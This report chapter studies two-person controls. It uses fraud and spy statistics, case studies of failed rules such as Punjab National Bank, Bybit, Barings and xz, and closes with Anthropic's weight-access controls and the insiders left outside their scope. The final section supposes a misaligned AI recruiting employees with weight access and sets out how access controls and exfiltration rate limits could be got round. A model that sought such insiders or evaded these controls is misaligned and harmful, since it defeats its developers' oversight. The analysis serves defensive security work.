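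## What fraud and espionage records show about collusion

Fraud and espionage records describe insiders who defected and often identify their partners, so they are better evidence about collusion than inspections, which show only whether people follow a rule on ordinary days. But the records leave out people who gave up on defecting because they couldn't find a partner, which makes it hard to judge from them how well two-person rules work.

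### Frauds by one person and by several

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys the examiners it certifies every two years. In 2025 it asked each of them to describe the largest occupational fraud they had investigated since January 2024. Occupational fraud is fraud by people against the organization they work for. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) analyzes the 2,402 usable responses out of 10,276 received. The cases come from 143 countries and territories. In each case, the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible.

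| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Range of the middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1,600,000 |

Collusion occurred in 49% of the frauds. When ACFE asked who else took part, 48% of the answers were other employees, 29% vendors, 11% customers and 12% somebody else. These percentages add up to 100%, but ACFE doesn't give their base. If each examiner with a collusive case gave one answer, a second employee took part in 48% of 49%, or about 24%, of all the frauds. If examiners could give several answers and the percentages are shares of all answers, the figure is higher, possibly as high as 49%.

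An employee who colludes in a fraud may not be a second signer. A warehouse worker who helps a manager carry off stock, for example, may have no power to approve or block anything. Vendors can help a defector get past an honest approver by sending inflated invoices that look genuine, which makes the approver a deceived signer. Some of the collusion is also inherent in the crime, since corruption featured in 45% of the cases and a bribe requires someone to pay it and someone to accept it.

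The examiners also named the main weakness that had allowed each fraud. They blamed a lack of internal controls in 33% of cases, an override of controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%. In the first group, there was often no rule for colluders to defeat. The 19% is harder to interpret because ACFE's list has no entry for collusion. An examiner who found that two signers had conspired might have chosen "override", so the figure may include both conspiracies and cases in which a boss used rank alone to bypass controls.

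### Why 49% is not a failure rate

It would be easy to conclude from these figures that dual control fails about half the time. A small example shows why that is wrong. Suppose that examiners record 196 frauds. Lone employees committed 100 of them, at firms without dual control. The other 96 happened at firms with dual control, where the defector persuaded the second signer to help. Collusion then accounts for 96 of 196 cases, or 49%. How often the rule failed depends on how many people tried to get past it:

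| Attempts at firms with dual control | Given up, refused or reported | Successful through collusion | Failure rate of the rule | Collusion's share of recorded frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 24 | 96 | 80% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 904 | 96 | 9.6% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 9,904 | 96 | about 1% | 49% |

The survey would look the same in all three cases, because nobody investigates a fraud that did not happen.

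A rule that works can make collusion look more common. If the firms without dual control adopted it, and it stopped 90 of the 100 lone frauds, examiners would record 106 frauds instead of 196. Collusion's share would rise from 49% to 91%, even though total frauds would fall by almost half.

ACFE's cases include firms with and without dual control, and its data don't show which are which. For each region, ACFE lists how many victim organizations had each of 18 controls, including surprise audits and job rotation, but the list doesn't include dual control or separation of duties. ACFE reports that median losses were 50% lower at organizations with surprise audits. A similar comparison for dual control would be useful, though firms that adopt it may also be more careful in other ways.

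Asking for each examiner's largest case probably also inflates the recorded share of collusion, since collusive frauds tend to be larger. Suppose one fraud in five is collusive, collusive frauds are always larger than lone ones, and every examiner has investigated five cases. The chance that an examiner's largest case is collusive is then 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Under the same extreme assumptions about size and caseload, a recorded 49% would correspond to a true share of only about 13%. The real distortion must be smaller, because many lone frauds are large, but it could still be considerable, since 29% of examiners in the survey had investigated more than 20 cases in two years.

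The true share of frauds that involve collusion could be higher or lower than the recorded worldwide figure of 49%, because some frauds go undetected. Tips exposed 43% of the recorded frauds, and a conspiracy has more people who can give it away than a lone fraud does, but an accomplice in the right job can hide the evidence. The share also varies by region, from 33% of cases in the United States and Canada to 72% in the highest region, so the worldwide figure depends partly on where the responding examiners work.

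### Why collusive frauds cost more

Frauds with three or more perpetrators cost almost six times as much as those by one person. ACFE plausibly suggests that this is partly because people working together can get around controls more easily. Seniority has an even larger association with losses. The median loss was $50,000 when the perpetrator was an ordinary employee, $125,000 for a manager, and $475,000 for an owner or executive. Executives control more money and can order subordinates to take part. If executives appear more often in collusive cases than in solo ones, the collusive cases would cost more even if having a partner made no difference.

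The size of a theft may also determine how many people take part, since stealing a truckload of goods takes more people than padding an expense claim. If collusion led to larger losses mainly by defeating internal checks, schemes with partners inside the firm should have the largest losses. In ACFE's data they had the smallest, with a median of $200,000, compared with $240,000 for schemes involving vendors and $372,000 for those involving customers.

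### American spies and their partners

Spies make a useful comparison because their crimes are closer to the theft of a dangerous secret than to false invoices. The U.S. Defense Department's personnel security research center keeps a database of Americans who spied on their own country. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) compared 150 of them and found that 86 (57%) acted alone, 39 (26%) in pairs, and 25 (17%) in groups of three or more.

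These are shares of people, so a ring of seven counts seven times. If we instead count cases, using the names that Herbig and Wiskoff list, there were 86 lone spies, 27 pairs and 8 groups, so 71% of cases involved only one person.

Many of the partners could not have served as second signers, because they had no authorized access. Ruby Schuler was an executive secretary at a defense contractor in California. On evenings and weekends she let her lover, James Harper, into her boss's office to photocopy secret documents from the safe. Harper had no clearance, so the pair included only one insider. If opening the safe had required two employees, they would have had to recruit a third person or find a way around the lock.

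Most spies could copy documents without anyone's approval, so the 29% figure is closer to the rate at which spies take partners when no rule forces them to. The rate may be higher in a workplace with a two-person rule, where a determined defector has to look for a partner.

Of the 32 spies in pairs or groups whose recruiter is known, 20 joined through a relative or friend and the rest through a foreign intelligence service. In Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), a later study of 209 people, relatives and friends brought in 21% of the recruits who began spying before 1980 and 43% of those who began afterwards. This supports the earlier assumption that a defector who needs a partner will probably ask a friend. Money was the most common motive for pairs, as it was for lone spies, but 5 of the 25 pair members with a single motive spied to please somebody, usually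 the partner.

Spies with partners also did better. The authorities caught 31% of lone spies before they could pass on any information, compared with 18% of those in pairs and 20% of those in groups. Among spies who did pass information, 45% of group members lasted at least five years, compared with 27% of lone spies.

The database is weak evidence that accomplices help a great deal and seldom inform on each other, because a spy whose colleague reported the first approach would probably appear in it as a lone spy caught at the first attempt, or not appear at all. The data on professional recruiters have the same problem. Herbig and Wiskoff found that all but one of the Americans whom foreign intelligence services recruited went on to pass information, but that count excludes everyone who turned a recruiter down. The database therefore cannot supply the two numbers that the recruiting model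 needs, the chance that a person accepts an approach and the chance that he or she reports it.

The database also covers only cases in the public record. Some spies' cases remain classified, and the government has sometimes avoided a trial to keep secrets out of court. The number of publicly known cases tripled in the 1980s, partly because of a change in prosecution policy and new laws in the 1970s.

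### Removals from nuclear weapons work

Employers might hope to estimate the share of potential defectors from the number of people who fail reliability screening. The longest series comes from the Personnel Reliability Program, the screening for American nuclear weapons work described earlier. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, collected its yearly figures:

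| Year | People in the program | Removed that year | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

These people had already passed an initial screening, so the figures show that one check at hiring is not enough. But the figures do not measure defection, because someone who abuses drugs or has a poor attitude can be unsuitable for the job without wanting to steal a warhead. Of about 66,000 removals between 1975 and 1990, 30% were for drug abuse, 20% for mental, physical or character traits, 16% for court-martials and similar misconduct, 15% for poor attitude, 11% for alcohol abuse and 8% for negligence.

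The program's purpose is also broader than catching traitors. The current manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), describes it as protecting both the safety and the security of the nuclear mission. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025), an official who loses confidence in someone's reliability can remove that person for that reason alone. An official who is unsure can suspend the person for three months at a time, up to a year.

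Policy can change the removal rate even if the number of dangerous people stays the same. Abrams attributes most of the decline in the 1980s to drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy introduced in 1981, which reduced drug use. The 1990 figure doesn't support his conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were working with nuclear weapons at any one time, because 1,900 is the number removed over the whole year. If each had been unfit for six months before removal, about 950 would have been at work on a given day, plus an unknown number whom nobody had noticed.

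Within about a year, a Marine guard connected with the Bangor submarine base in Washington State shot himself in a guard tower, and three other servicemen connected with the base killed seven people between them. All four had passed the program, and recent reviews had found nothing wrong. None of these acts involved a nuclear weapon, but they show that the program can miss dangerous people even though it removes thousands of others.

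Defection appears to be much rarer than unreliability. In 1985, the peak year, 35 Americans are known to have spied or tried to, when 4.3 million people held Defense Department clearances. That is about 1 for every 120,000 clearance holders, while the nuclear program removed about 1 in 31 of its members that year. The comparison is imperfect, because many spies escape detection and about a quarter of the known ones held no clearance when they began. But even if there were a hundred spies for each known one, the rate would be about 1 in 1,200, far below the 1% in the earlier illustrations.

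Warning signs have the same limitation as removals. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of the spies had shown at least one problem that security officials look for, such as debt, drug use or close foreign ties, but they caution that nobody knows how common these problems are among loyal employees. If one in ten of the 2.1 million people who held clearances in 2000 had such a problem, there would be 210,000 of them, compared with 150 known spies in more than half a century.

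### Data that would give a failure rate

To measure how often a two-person rule fails, an employer would have to record every improper request that reached a second signer and whether the signer refused, reported it, approved it in good faith or knowingly helped. Payment systems already log rejected requests, but usually not whether they were dishonest or contained a typing error. The employer would also have to investigate a random sample of approved requests, since successful frauds may otherwise stay hidden.

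Those records would still omit people whom the rule deterred. A bank could estimate the rule's total benefit, including deterrence, by introducing dual control at its branches in random order and comparing losses at branches that had it with losses at branches still waiting for it.

Collusion is so rare that an employer may have to measure it with the planted requests described earlier, made so plainly improper that only a willing accomplice would agree. If 300 signers received such a request and none agreed, the employer could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% would accept that offer, because a true rate of 1% would produce at least one acceptance about 95% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 signers, more than most employers have. The tests would also have to imitate how real defectors recruit, and an offer from a near-stranger is a poor substitute for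 one from a friend or spouse.

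## Cases in which a rule failed or was missing

Crime statistics count the people who took part in a fraud or theft but rarely show how many the crime needed, while individual cases often do. The important facts in each of the nine cases below are which rule applied, how many people knowingly took part, what defeated the rule and what changed afterwards.

### Willing partners

In February 2018, Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned bank in India, disclosed a fraud at a single branch in Mumbai. The branch issued letters of undertaking, which are guarantees that let an importer borrow from another bank overseas. If the importer does not repay, the issuing bank must. The branch sent these letters over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other instructions. One employee entered each message and another approved it.

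Investigators accused people in both roles. According to the court record in *K.V. Brahmaji Rao* (2025), deputy manager Gokulnath Shetty and clerk Manoj Kharat issued eight letters worth $44.2 million in six days in February 2017. The three diamond firms that benefited had provided no security. The two men allegedly also kept the letters out of the bank's core system, its main set of books.

The failure to record the letters in the bank's books was as important as the collusion. The bank's SWIFT terminals were not linked to its books, so somebody had to enter each letter there by hand. Colleagues who reviewed the books could have acted as an independent check on the two signers, but they had no entries to review.

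Two people were enough to send a SWIFT message at Punjab National Bank, but investigators accused many more. In May 2018, India's Central Bureau of Investigation charged 22 defendants, including the bank's former head and three firms, over a fraud of about 65 billion rupees ($962 million) (Prusty, Mukherjee and Jadhav, *CBI charges former PNB head, 21 others in bank fraud case*). A second set of charges named the branch's managers and an internal auditor, among others (The Hindu, *CBI files second chargesheet in PNB-Nirav Modi fraud case*). India's central bank had repeatedly warned banks in 2016 about misuse of SWIFT, and investigators allege that a general manager sent a misleading reply to its questions (Firstpost, *PNB scam CBI accuses top executives at fraud-hit bank of misleading RBI*). These are charges, not convictions, and a manager who failed to investigate may have been careless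 without being part of a conspiracy.

The bank discovered the scheme after Shetty retired. In January 2018, by the bank's account, the firms asked for new letters, and the officials now at the branch told them to deposit the full amount in cash. The firms objected that they had never had to do this before. The officials searched the books for the earlier letters and found nothing. The central bank then set a deadline for banks to link SWIFT to their books, and in March 2018 it banned letters of undertaking.

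John Walker, a communications specialist in the U.S. Navy, sold code material to the Soviet Union from at least 1967 until he retired from the Navy in 1976, according to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*. He recruited a friend, Jerry Whitworth, who had similar access, and later his brother and son. The FBI arrested all four in 1985. The ring's members largely worked in succession. Walker copied secret keys alone and Whitworth did the same after him, so each theft needed only one person.

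Opinions differ on what went wrong. In *Command and Control Security*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Unkenholz (1989) blamed the administration of personnel security, because the coding equipment had worked as designed. Laura Heath, an Army major, put more weight on the design of the whole system in her 2005 master's thesis. In the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, she asks why the system was so defenseless against "one rogue sailor, acting alone." In the rest of the abstract, reproduced in Whitecaps' *Masters thesis analysis of spy case* (2005), she blames hasty background investigations, but also finds that far too many people had access to the keys and that audits could not detect copying even in theory. Counting documents can show that one is missing, but not that someone has photographed one and put it back.

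Heath's diagnosis is the more useful one, because Walker might have passed even a better background check, while a second person in the room would have made it much harder for him to photograph anything. In November 1985, the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices, set up after the arrests, recommended in *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* that, with some exceptions, nobody should work alone where Top Secret material was in use or stored. It also proposed a special program for people with access to large amounts of code material. At the time, the Defense Department formally monitored continuing reliability only for people who worked with nuclear weapons.

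These were recommendations, and the commission avoided tying them to the pending prosecutions. One source on what the Navy then did is a reader's comment on a blog post by Schneier (2005). The reader, who says he served at the time, recalls that code material came under two-person control after Walker's arrest. He says the Navy divided everyone who handled it into two groups, which made scheduling very difficult. This is weak evidence, but it agrees with later Navy manuals, which require two people to be present when anyone handles Top Secret keys.

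Under such a rule, Walker would have needed an accomplice at every posting. He did try to recruit people, but he did not always succeed. His daughter, who served in the Army, turned him down but did not report him at the time, which is a silent refusal in the recruiting model discussed earlier. His former wife had known about his spying for years but went to the FBI only in late 1984, when he had been spying for about 17 years.

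### Keyholders under threat

Walker and Shetty, if the charges are right, found willing partners. The robbers at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport used force instead. Two guards held the keys to the vault, and each knew only part of the combination. A third employee, Anthony Black, could not open the vault, but he gave the robbers a key to the front door, details of the alarm and the names of the two guards who could.

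Six armed men entered early on November 26, 1983. Pedersen recounts that they poured flammable liquid over the two guards and threatened them until they gave in. The gang left with three tons of gold. The rule stopped Black from stealing the gold alone or with any one colleague. But the robbers knew from Black whom to threaten, so they didn't need a second defector.

Courts later convicted Black and two of the robbers. Accounts of the aftermath mostly cover the search for the gold and offer little evidence on whether the company changed its vault procedure. The case shows that employers need to protect a list of keyholders almost as carefully as the keys.

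The robbers of the Northern Bank in Belfast may not have needed even one willing insider. On the night of December 19, 2004, one group took over the home of Chris Ward, a bank official, while another, after posing as police officers, took over the home of his supervisor, Kevin McMullan. The gang drove Ward to McMullan's house, kidnapped McMullan's wife, and told both men what to do the next day. Ward and McMullan, who had keys to the vault, went to work on Monday as usual, stayed until their colleagues left at 6 p.m., and then let the gang in. The gang took £26.5 million over the next two hours.

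Prosecutors later charged Ward with helping to plan the robbery, but the case collapsed in 2008 and the court acquitted him, so nobody has proved that any employee took part willingly. The bank recalled its banknotes and issued new ones in different colors (banks in Northern Ireland print their own). This made much of the stolen money hard to spend but did not protect future pairs of keyholders.

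The second key made the robbery harder because the gang had to control two homes instead of one for a night and a day, which took more people and gave neighbors and relatives more chances to raise the alarm. But an organized gang that can hold one family can probably hold two. A time-lock that nobody can override gives more protection, because threatening a keyholder cannot make it open sooner. Requiring a third approval from someone in another city, whose name the local staff do not know, also gives more protection.

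### A false screen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, required several people to sign before anyone could move money out of its main store of ether, a digital currency. On February 21, 2025, the signers unknowingly gave thieves control of the store when they approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts. Ben Zhou, the chief executive, signed last. The thieves took about $1.5 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

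The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Investigators hired by Bybit traced the deception to the supplier of the software signers used to review transfers. The thieves had broken into the supplier's systems and altered what Bybit's staff saw. No public evidence suggests that anyone at Bybit knowingly helped.

Every required person signed, so the rule worked as written, but they all relied on the same supplier for information about the transfer. Suppose a signer who checks a transfer through a separate source has a 20% chance of missing a false one. Three signers using separate sources would all miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three look at the same altered screen, the second and third add almost no protection, and requiring ten signers would hardly be safer.

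Afterwards the supplier rebuilt its systems, and security companies urged signers to confirm the details of each transfer on a separate device. This helps only if the device shows the details in a form people can understand, because a signer who sees a long string of characters and presses "confirm" has not made an independent check.

### Insiders who needed nobody else

Barings, a London merchant bank, had no second signer at its Singapore futures business. Nick Leeson was head trader there and also ran the back office, which recorded the trades and settled the payments. Banks normally separate these jobs so that a trader who loses money cannot decide how the loss appears in the books.

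Leeson hid his losses in account 88888, which he opened in July 1992. The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision, which investigated the collapse, put the hidden loss at £23 million at the end of 1993 and £208 million a year later. The loss had reached £827 million, more than Barings could cover, by the time the bank failed in late February 1995.

Barings' internal auditors visited Singapore in the summer of 1994, noticed that Leeson controlled both the front and back offices, and recommended that he give up several back-office duties. Managers accepted the advice but did not carry it out. If they had done so promptly, somebody else would have had to reconcile the accounts while the bank could still survive the loss.

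The supervisors concluded that one person had apparently carried out the unauthorized trading, and that a failure of the most basic controls had let him continue. Inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance minister were more skeptical of senior managers' claims that they had not known about the account, but neither inquiry found that Leeson had needed an accomplice. His clerks worked for him, and when the outside auditors asked about a large gap in the accounts, he satisfied them with forged documents.

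The Dutch bank ING bought Barings for £1, and Leeson went to prison. The supervisors' report listed clear separation of duties among its main lessons, and separating trading from settlement became a standard requirement of bank regulators. Barings' managers already knew this principle in 1994, but they had no deadline for applying it, and nobody had the power to stop Leeson's trading until they did.

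Whoever planted a backdoor in the software package xz began as an outsider. The package compresses data and is part of most versions of the Linux operating system. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone. In 2021, the attacker, using the name Jia Tan, began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same person or group, complained about Collin's slow pace and urged him to share control. By early 2023, Jia Tan could publish new versions.

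In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor. A month later, a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that logging in to a test computer took about half a second longer than it should. He investigated, found the backdoor and announced it publicly on March 29. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux, which limited the damage.

XZ Utils, an open-source compression project, had no rule requiring a second person to approve a release. A contributor using the name Jia Tan earned enough trust to publish releases alone, and in 2024 published two that contained a backdoor. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name, or whether it was one person. Lasse Collin, the project's original maintainer, took back control, removed the backdoor and published a clean version. Groups that support open-source software warned other maintainers about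 similar attempts to take over projects.

A second approver would have helped only if that approver was a different person from the attacker. The accounts that pressed Collin show how easily one attacker can appear to be several people online, and an attacker who has waited two years for one position of trust might wait longer for two. A project with a single unpaid maintainer may also have no second person to ask. Employers have less of a problem because they can meet their staff, but a patient defector can still do excellent work for years and pass every check before defecting.

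### Alone in the room

A lone defector can also wait for the other person to leave. On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit during the flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot then set the autopilot to descend and kept the door locked. He did not respond to the captain's requests to be let in, knocking on the door, or calls from air traffic controllers. The aircraft crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

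This account comes from *Accident to the Airbus A320-211 registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings*, a report by the French air accident investigators (BEA). A BEA summary adds that the co-pilot had practiced the same autopilot settings on the previous flight, also while alone. The flight needed two pilots, but no European rule required two people to be in the cockpit at all times. The captain could not get back in through the reinforced door, which airlines had adopted after September 11, 2001 to keep attackers out.

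Three days later, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, recommended that at least two crew members, including at least one qualified pilot, be in the cockpit at all times. In practice, a flight attendant would enter the cockpit when a pilot went to the toilet. A task force then advised keeping the recommendation but reviewing its benefits after a year, according to FlightGlobal.

The rule did not last. BEA's final report in March 2016 did not recommend requiring a second person in the cockpit. Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016) reports that the investigators thought it impossible to design a system that prevents threats from both inside and outside the cockpit. They focused on medical checks because the co-pilot had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms and the system depended on pilots to report their own illnesses. Later that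 year, EASA let each airline decide whether to keep the rule after assessing its own risks. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and its sister airlines dropped it in June 2017.

The airlines' main argument against the rule was that swaps opened the cockpit door more often and for longer, at moments a hijacker in the cabin could predict. The rule also gave many more people a reason to be in the cockpit, and flight attendants do not go through the same medical checks as pilots. Critics added that an attendant might not recognize a dangerous setting or be able to overpower a pilot.

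This last argument is weaker than it sounds. The Germanwings descent took about ten minutes, and an attendant in the cockpit who heard the captain knocking could have opened the door without having to understand the autopilot or win a fight. The argument about hijackers is stronger, but the airlines published no estimate of how much risk the swaps added. Both dangers are so rare that accident records can hardly show which is greater.

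Having a second person present can also fail to prevent harm. In 1999 the captain of EgyptAir Flight 990 left a relief pilot alone at the controls and returned after the aircraft had begun to dive. He tried to pull it up, but it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people aboard. American investigators attributed the crash to the relief pilot's actions, while Egyptian officials blamed a mechanical fault. If the Americans were right, even a fully trained second person returned too late to save the aircraft. Unlike a missile officer, who can prevent a launch by doing nothing, a pilot has to act to stop a colleague from crashing an aircraft.

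The FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a single government scientist, a case this report discusses with biological laboratories. A 2014 incident in Belgium suggested that nuclear power plants are also vulnerable to a lone act. On August 5, somebody opened a valve by hand at the Doel 4 reactor and drained the 65,000 liters of oil that lubricated its steam turbine. The valve was there to empty the oil quickly in a fire. The reactor shut down automatically, and the incident did not affect its nuclear part, but it severely damaged the turbine. Repairs and lost production cost nearly €140 million, according to BRF, Belgium's German-language public broadcaster.

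The saboteur had also turned around the sign that showed the valve's position so that it still read "closed," and anyone who glanced at it in passing would have seen nothing wrong.

Investigators concluded that the saboteur was an employee or contractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area, but they never identified the person. The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that no camera covered the valve. BRF adds that the plant had not tailored its access badges closely enough to each person's job, which left too many possible suspects. Investigators also found signs of earlier tampering, including locks filled with glue. The authorities closed the file in 2022. One person could have opened the valve alone, but how many people took part is unknown.

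The Belgian nuclear regulator required a "four eyes" rule only afterwards, and descriptions of it differ. According to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*, employees at both of the country's nuclear plants could enter certain areas only in pairs. Dierick (2015), in *Stand van zaken van de veiligheid van de Belgische kerncentrales*, records that the regulator's head, Jan Bens, told a parliamentary committee that two people had to check every operation visually.

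Double-checking every operation catches an honest worker who turns the wrong valve, but a saboteur does not announce an operation for a colleague to check. Requiring workers to enter in pairs would have given the saboteur a witness and helped the investigation, since the plant would have known which pairs had been near the valve. Two people can still drift apart in a large turbine hall, as they could among the NSA's server racks, which is one reason the extra cameras that the regulator demanded are also useful. Electrabel's *Doel 4* lists the operator's new measures, including cameras, additional locks and stricter access controls, but does not mention working in pairs.

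### Attempts that a second person stopped

Cases in which the second person succeeded are much harder to find. One example is the officials in Mumbai who asked a familiar customer for a cash deposit in January 2018. They had no part in the earlier scheme, and they stopped it by applying the ordinary rule to that customer.

In another bank case, in February 2016, thieves used stolen credentials at Bangladesh's central bank to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 requests for transfers worth about $951 million. The New York bank stopped 30 of them, partly because an address contained the word "Jupiter," which happened to match a name on a sanctions list. Of the five that went through, a bank along the route questioned one for $20 million because the sender had misspelled "foundation." The thieves kept the other $81 million. Checks by other banks blocked more than 90% of the money, but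 much more might have gone through if the address had been different and the spelling correct.

The best-known refusal in a nuclear setting took place on a Soviet submarine during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. American ships were dropping small explosive charges to force it to the surface. According to a crew member, Vadim Orlov, the exhausted captain ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, helped talk him out of it. The story rests largely on recollections from decades later, and other veterans have questioned parts of it. The case is evidence that a colleague can restrain a bad decision, but it is weak evidence about deliberate betrayal, because the captain apparently believed that war might have started and was not defecting.

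Some plots end even earlier, when the first person approached reports them. In 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, offered an employee of the carmaker Tesla in Nevada $1 million to plant malicious software in the company's network. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and Kriuchkov later pleaded guilty. His plan needed only one insider, and a rule requiring two would have forced him to approach at least one more person.

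The public record contains few clear examples of a second signer who knowingly blocked a dishonest colleague. As with the fraud records, this doesn't mean such cases are rare, because a company that discovers an attempt usually has little to gain from publicizing it.

### How many people each case took

Only four of the nine cases tested a rule that required a second person for the act itself. At Punjab National Bank, the second signer allegedly took part willingly. Robbers coerced the keyholders at Brink's-Mat and the Northern Bank, and thieves deceived the signers at Bybit. In the other five cases, no second person had to approve the act or be present, so one person was enough, though more than one may have taken part at Doel 4 or used the name Jia Tan.

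These proportions don't show how often each kind of failure happens. The cases are famous because they were large or dramatic, which favors some kinds of failure over others. A gang that holds two families hostage gets far more news coverage than two clerks who share the proceeds of a false invoice, so collusion can be common in fraud surveys and still rare in this list. Like those surveys, the list also leaves out attempts that the rules stopped.

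The cases show that getting a second signature does not always require a second defector. An employer who planned only for collusion would have missed how the attackers got in at Bybit and the Northern Bank, and would have had no reason to look at the valve in Doel.

| Case | Rule at the time | Insiders known or alleged to have taken part knowingly | What defeated the rule, or made one unnecessary | What changed afterwards |
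|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punjab National Bank, disclosed 2018 | One employee entered a message, another approved it | At least two, allegedly more | Collusion, and letters kept out of the books | Banks had to link SWIFT to their books; the central bank banned the letters |
| Walker spy ring, 1967–1985 | No effective two-person control of the keys | Four over the years, one for each theft | Lone access; Walker recruited a successor | Two-person handling of code material |
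| Brink's-Mat, 1983 | Two guards with keys and separate parts of a combination | One, who could not open the vault | Inside information, then threats | Convictions; no well-documented change to the rule |
| Northern Bank, 2004 | Two officials with vault keys | None proved | Hostage-taking at two homes | The bank replaced its banknotes |
| Barings, 1995 | Separation recommended but not carried out | One | One man ran both trading and settlement | Regulators insisted on separating the two |
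| Bybit, 2025 | Several signers for each transfer | None known | All signers relied on the same altered display | Supplier rebuilt its systems; advice to check on a separate device |
| xz, 2024 | None for releases | One trusted account; number of people unknown | Trust built up over two years | Original maintainer took back control; warnings to other projects |
| Germanwings 9525, 2015 | Two pilots, but one could leave | One | Co-pilot waited until he was alone and locked the door | Two people in the cockpit, optional from 2016 and dropped by Lufthansa in 2017 |
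| Doel 4, 2014 | None at the valve | Unknown, at least one | Unwatched access and a reversed sign | "Four eyes" rule, cameras and stricter badges |

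## Two-person controls in AI companies and data centers

Insiders at AI companies may steal secrets without any AI asking them to. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers. According to the indictment, he pasted confidential files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account, all without anyone's approval. The indictment also says that a colleague later scanned Ding's badge at an American office while he was in China.

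Model weights should be easier to guard than documents because they are very large and few employees need to copy them. At least two leading developers say a second person has to approve access to their model weights.

### What Anthropic has in place

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called for two-person controls in *Frontier Model Security* in July 2023. In the design it described, nobody has permanent access to critical systems, and a coworker has to approve each period of temporary access. Anthropic noted that large technology firms already worked this way and argued that small AI developers could too.

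By May 2025 Anthropic had automated the rule for its own weights. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access must prove their identity with a physical security key, write a justification, and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically, but the second person does not approve what the employee does with it. Anthropic partly makes up for this by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If, for illustration, a model took up 2 terabytes and the limit were 100 megabits per second, a defector could copy 45 gigabytes in an hour, or about 2% of the model, and would need about 44 hours to copy all of it. In 2025 Anthropic called its actual limits preliminary.

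Anthropic said in a February 2026 risk report that a second employee still had to approve access to weights and to "other sensitive resources." It also said that users of privileged cloud accounts had to log in again every hour, and that technical controls kept anyone from writing the weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, commits the company to keeping protections at least as robust as those of 2025 but allows specifics to change. Anthropic could therefore replace second-person approval with a measure it considered equally robust.

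Two statements by Anthropic suggest that the rule has had gaps. In May 2025, the company listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, without saying how many exceptions there were or who could grant them. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) lists among the year's achievements a reduction in the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Some people and programs therefore still had standing access years after the company recommended that nobody should. If such an account can read the weights, whoever controls it can do so without a second person's approval.

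### The insiders left out of scope

Anthropic's May 2025 protections are part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard meant to stop most attackers from stealing model weights. The attackers it covers include criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and some employees. ASL-3 covers what Anthropic calls "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access or can request temporary access.

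The definitions depend only on access, although the labels suggest a difference in skill. An engineer who is allowed to request access counts as sophisticated, and one who is not counts as basic.

Anthropic added this exclusion on May 14, 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Before then, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," such as an expert employee working for a foreign intelligence service.

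The excluded employees still have to follow the two-person rule. The exclusion means that Anthropic does not claim its defenses would stop them. This matters because the people who can request access are the ones a misaligned AI would most want to recruit. Anthropic presents the rule mainly as protection against outsiders who take over one employee's account, a problem that a second signer handles well.

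When Anthropic announced ASL-3, it said it would keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders. Nine months later, such insiders were still out of scope, and the company said that defending against them would take security investments beyond what it had achieved. That assessment is candid, and probably realistic for any company whose researchers work with the weights every day.

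In November 2025 the line became the subject of a public dispute. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, because it had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams yet ran Claude in data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, he argued, that company's spies would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.

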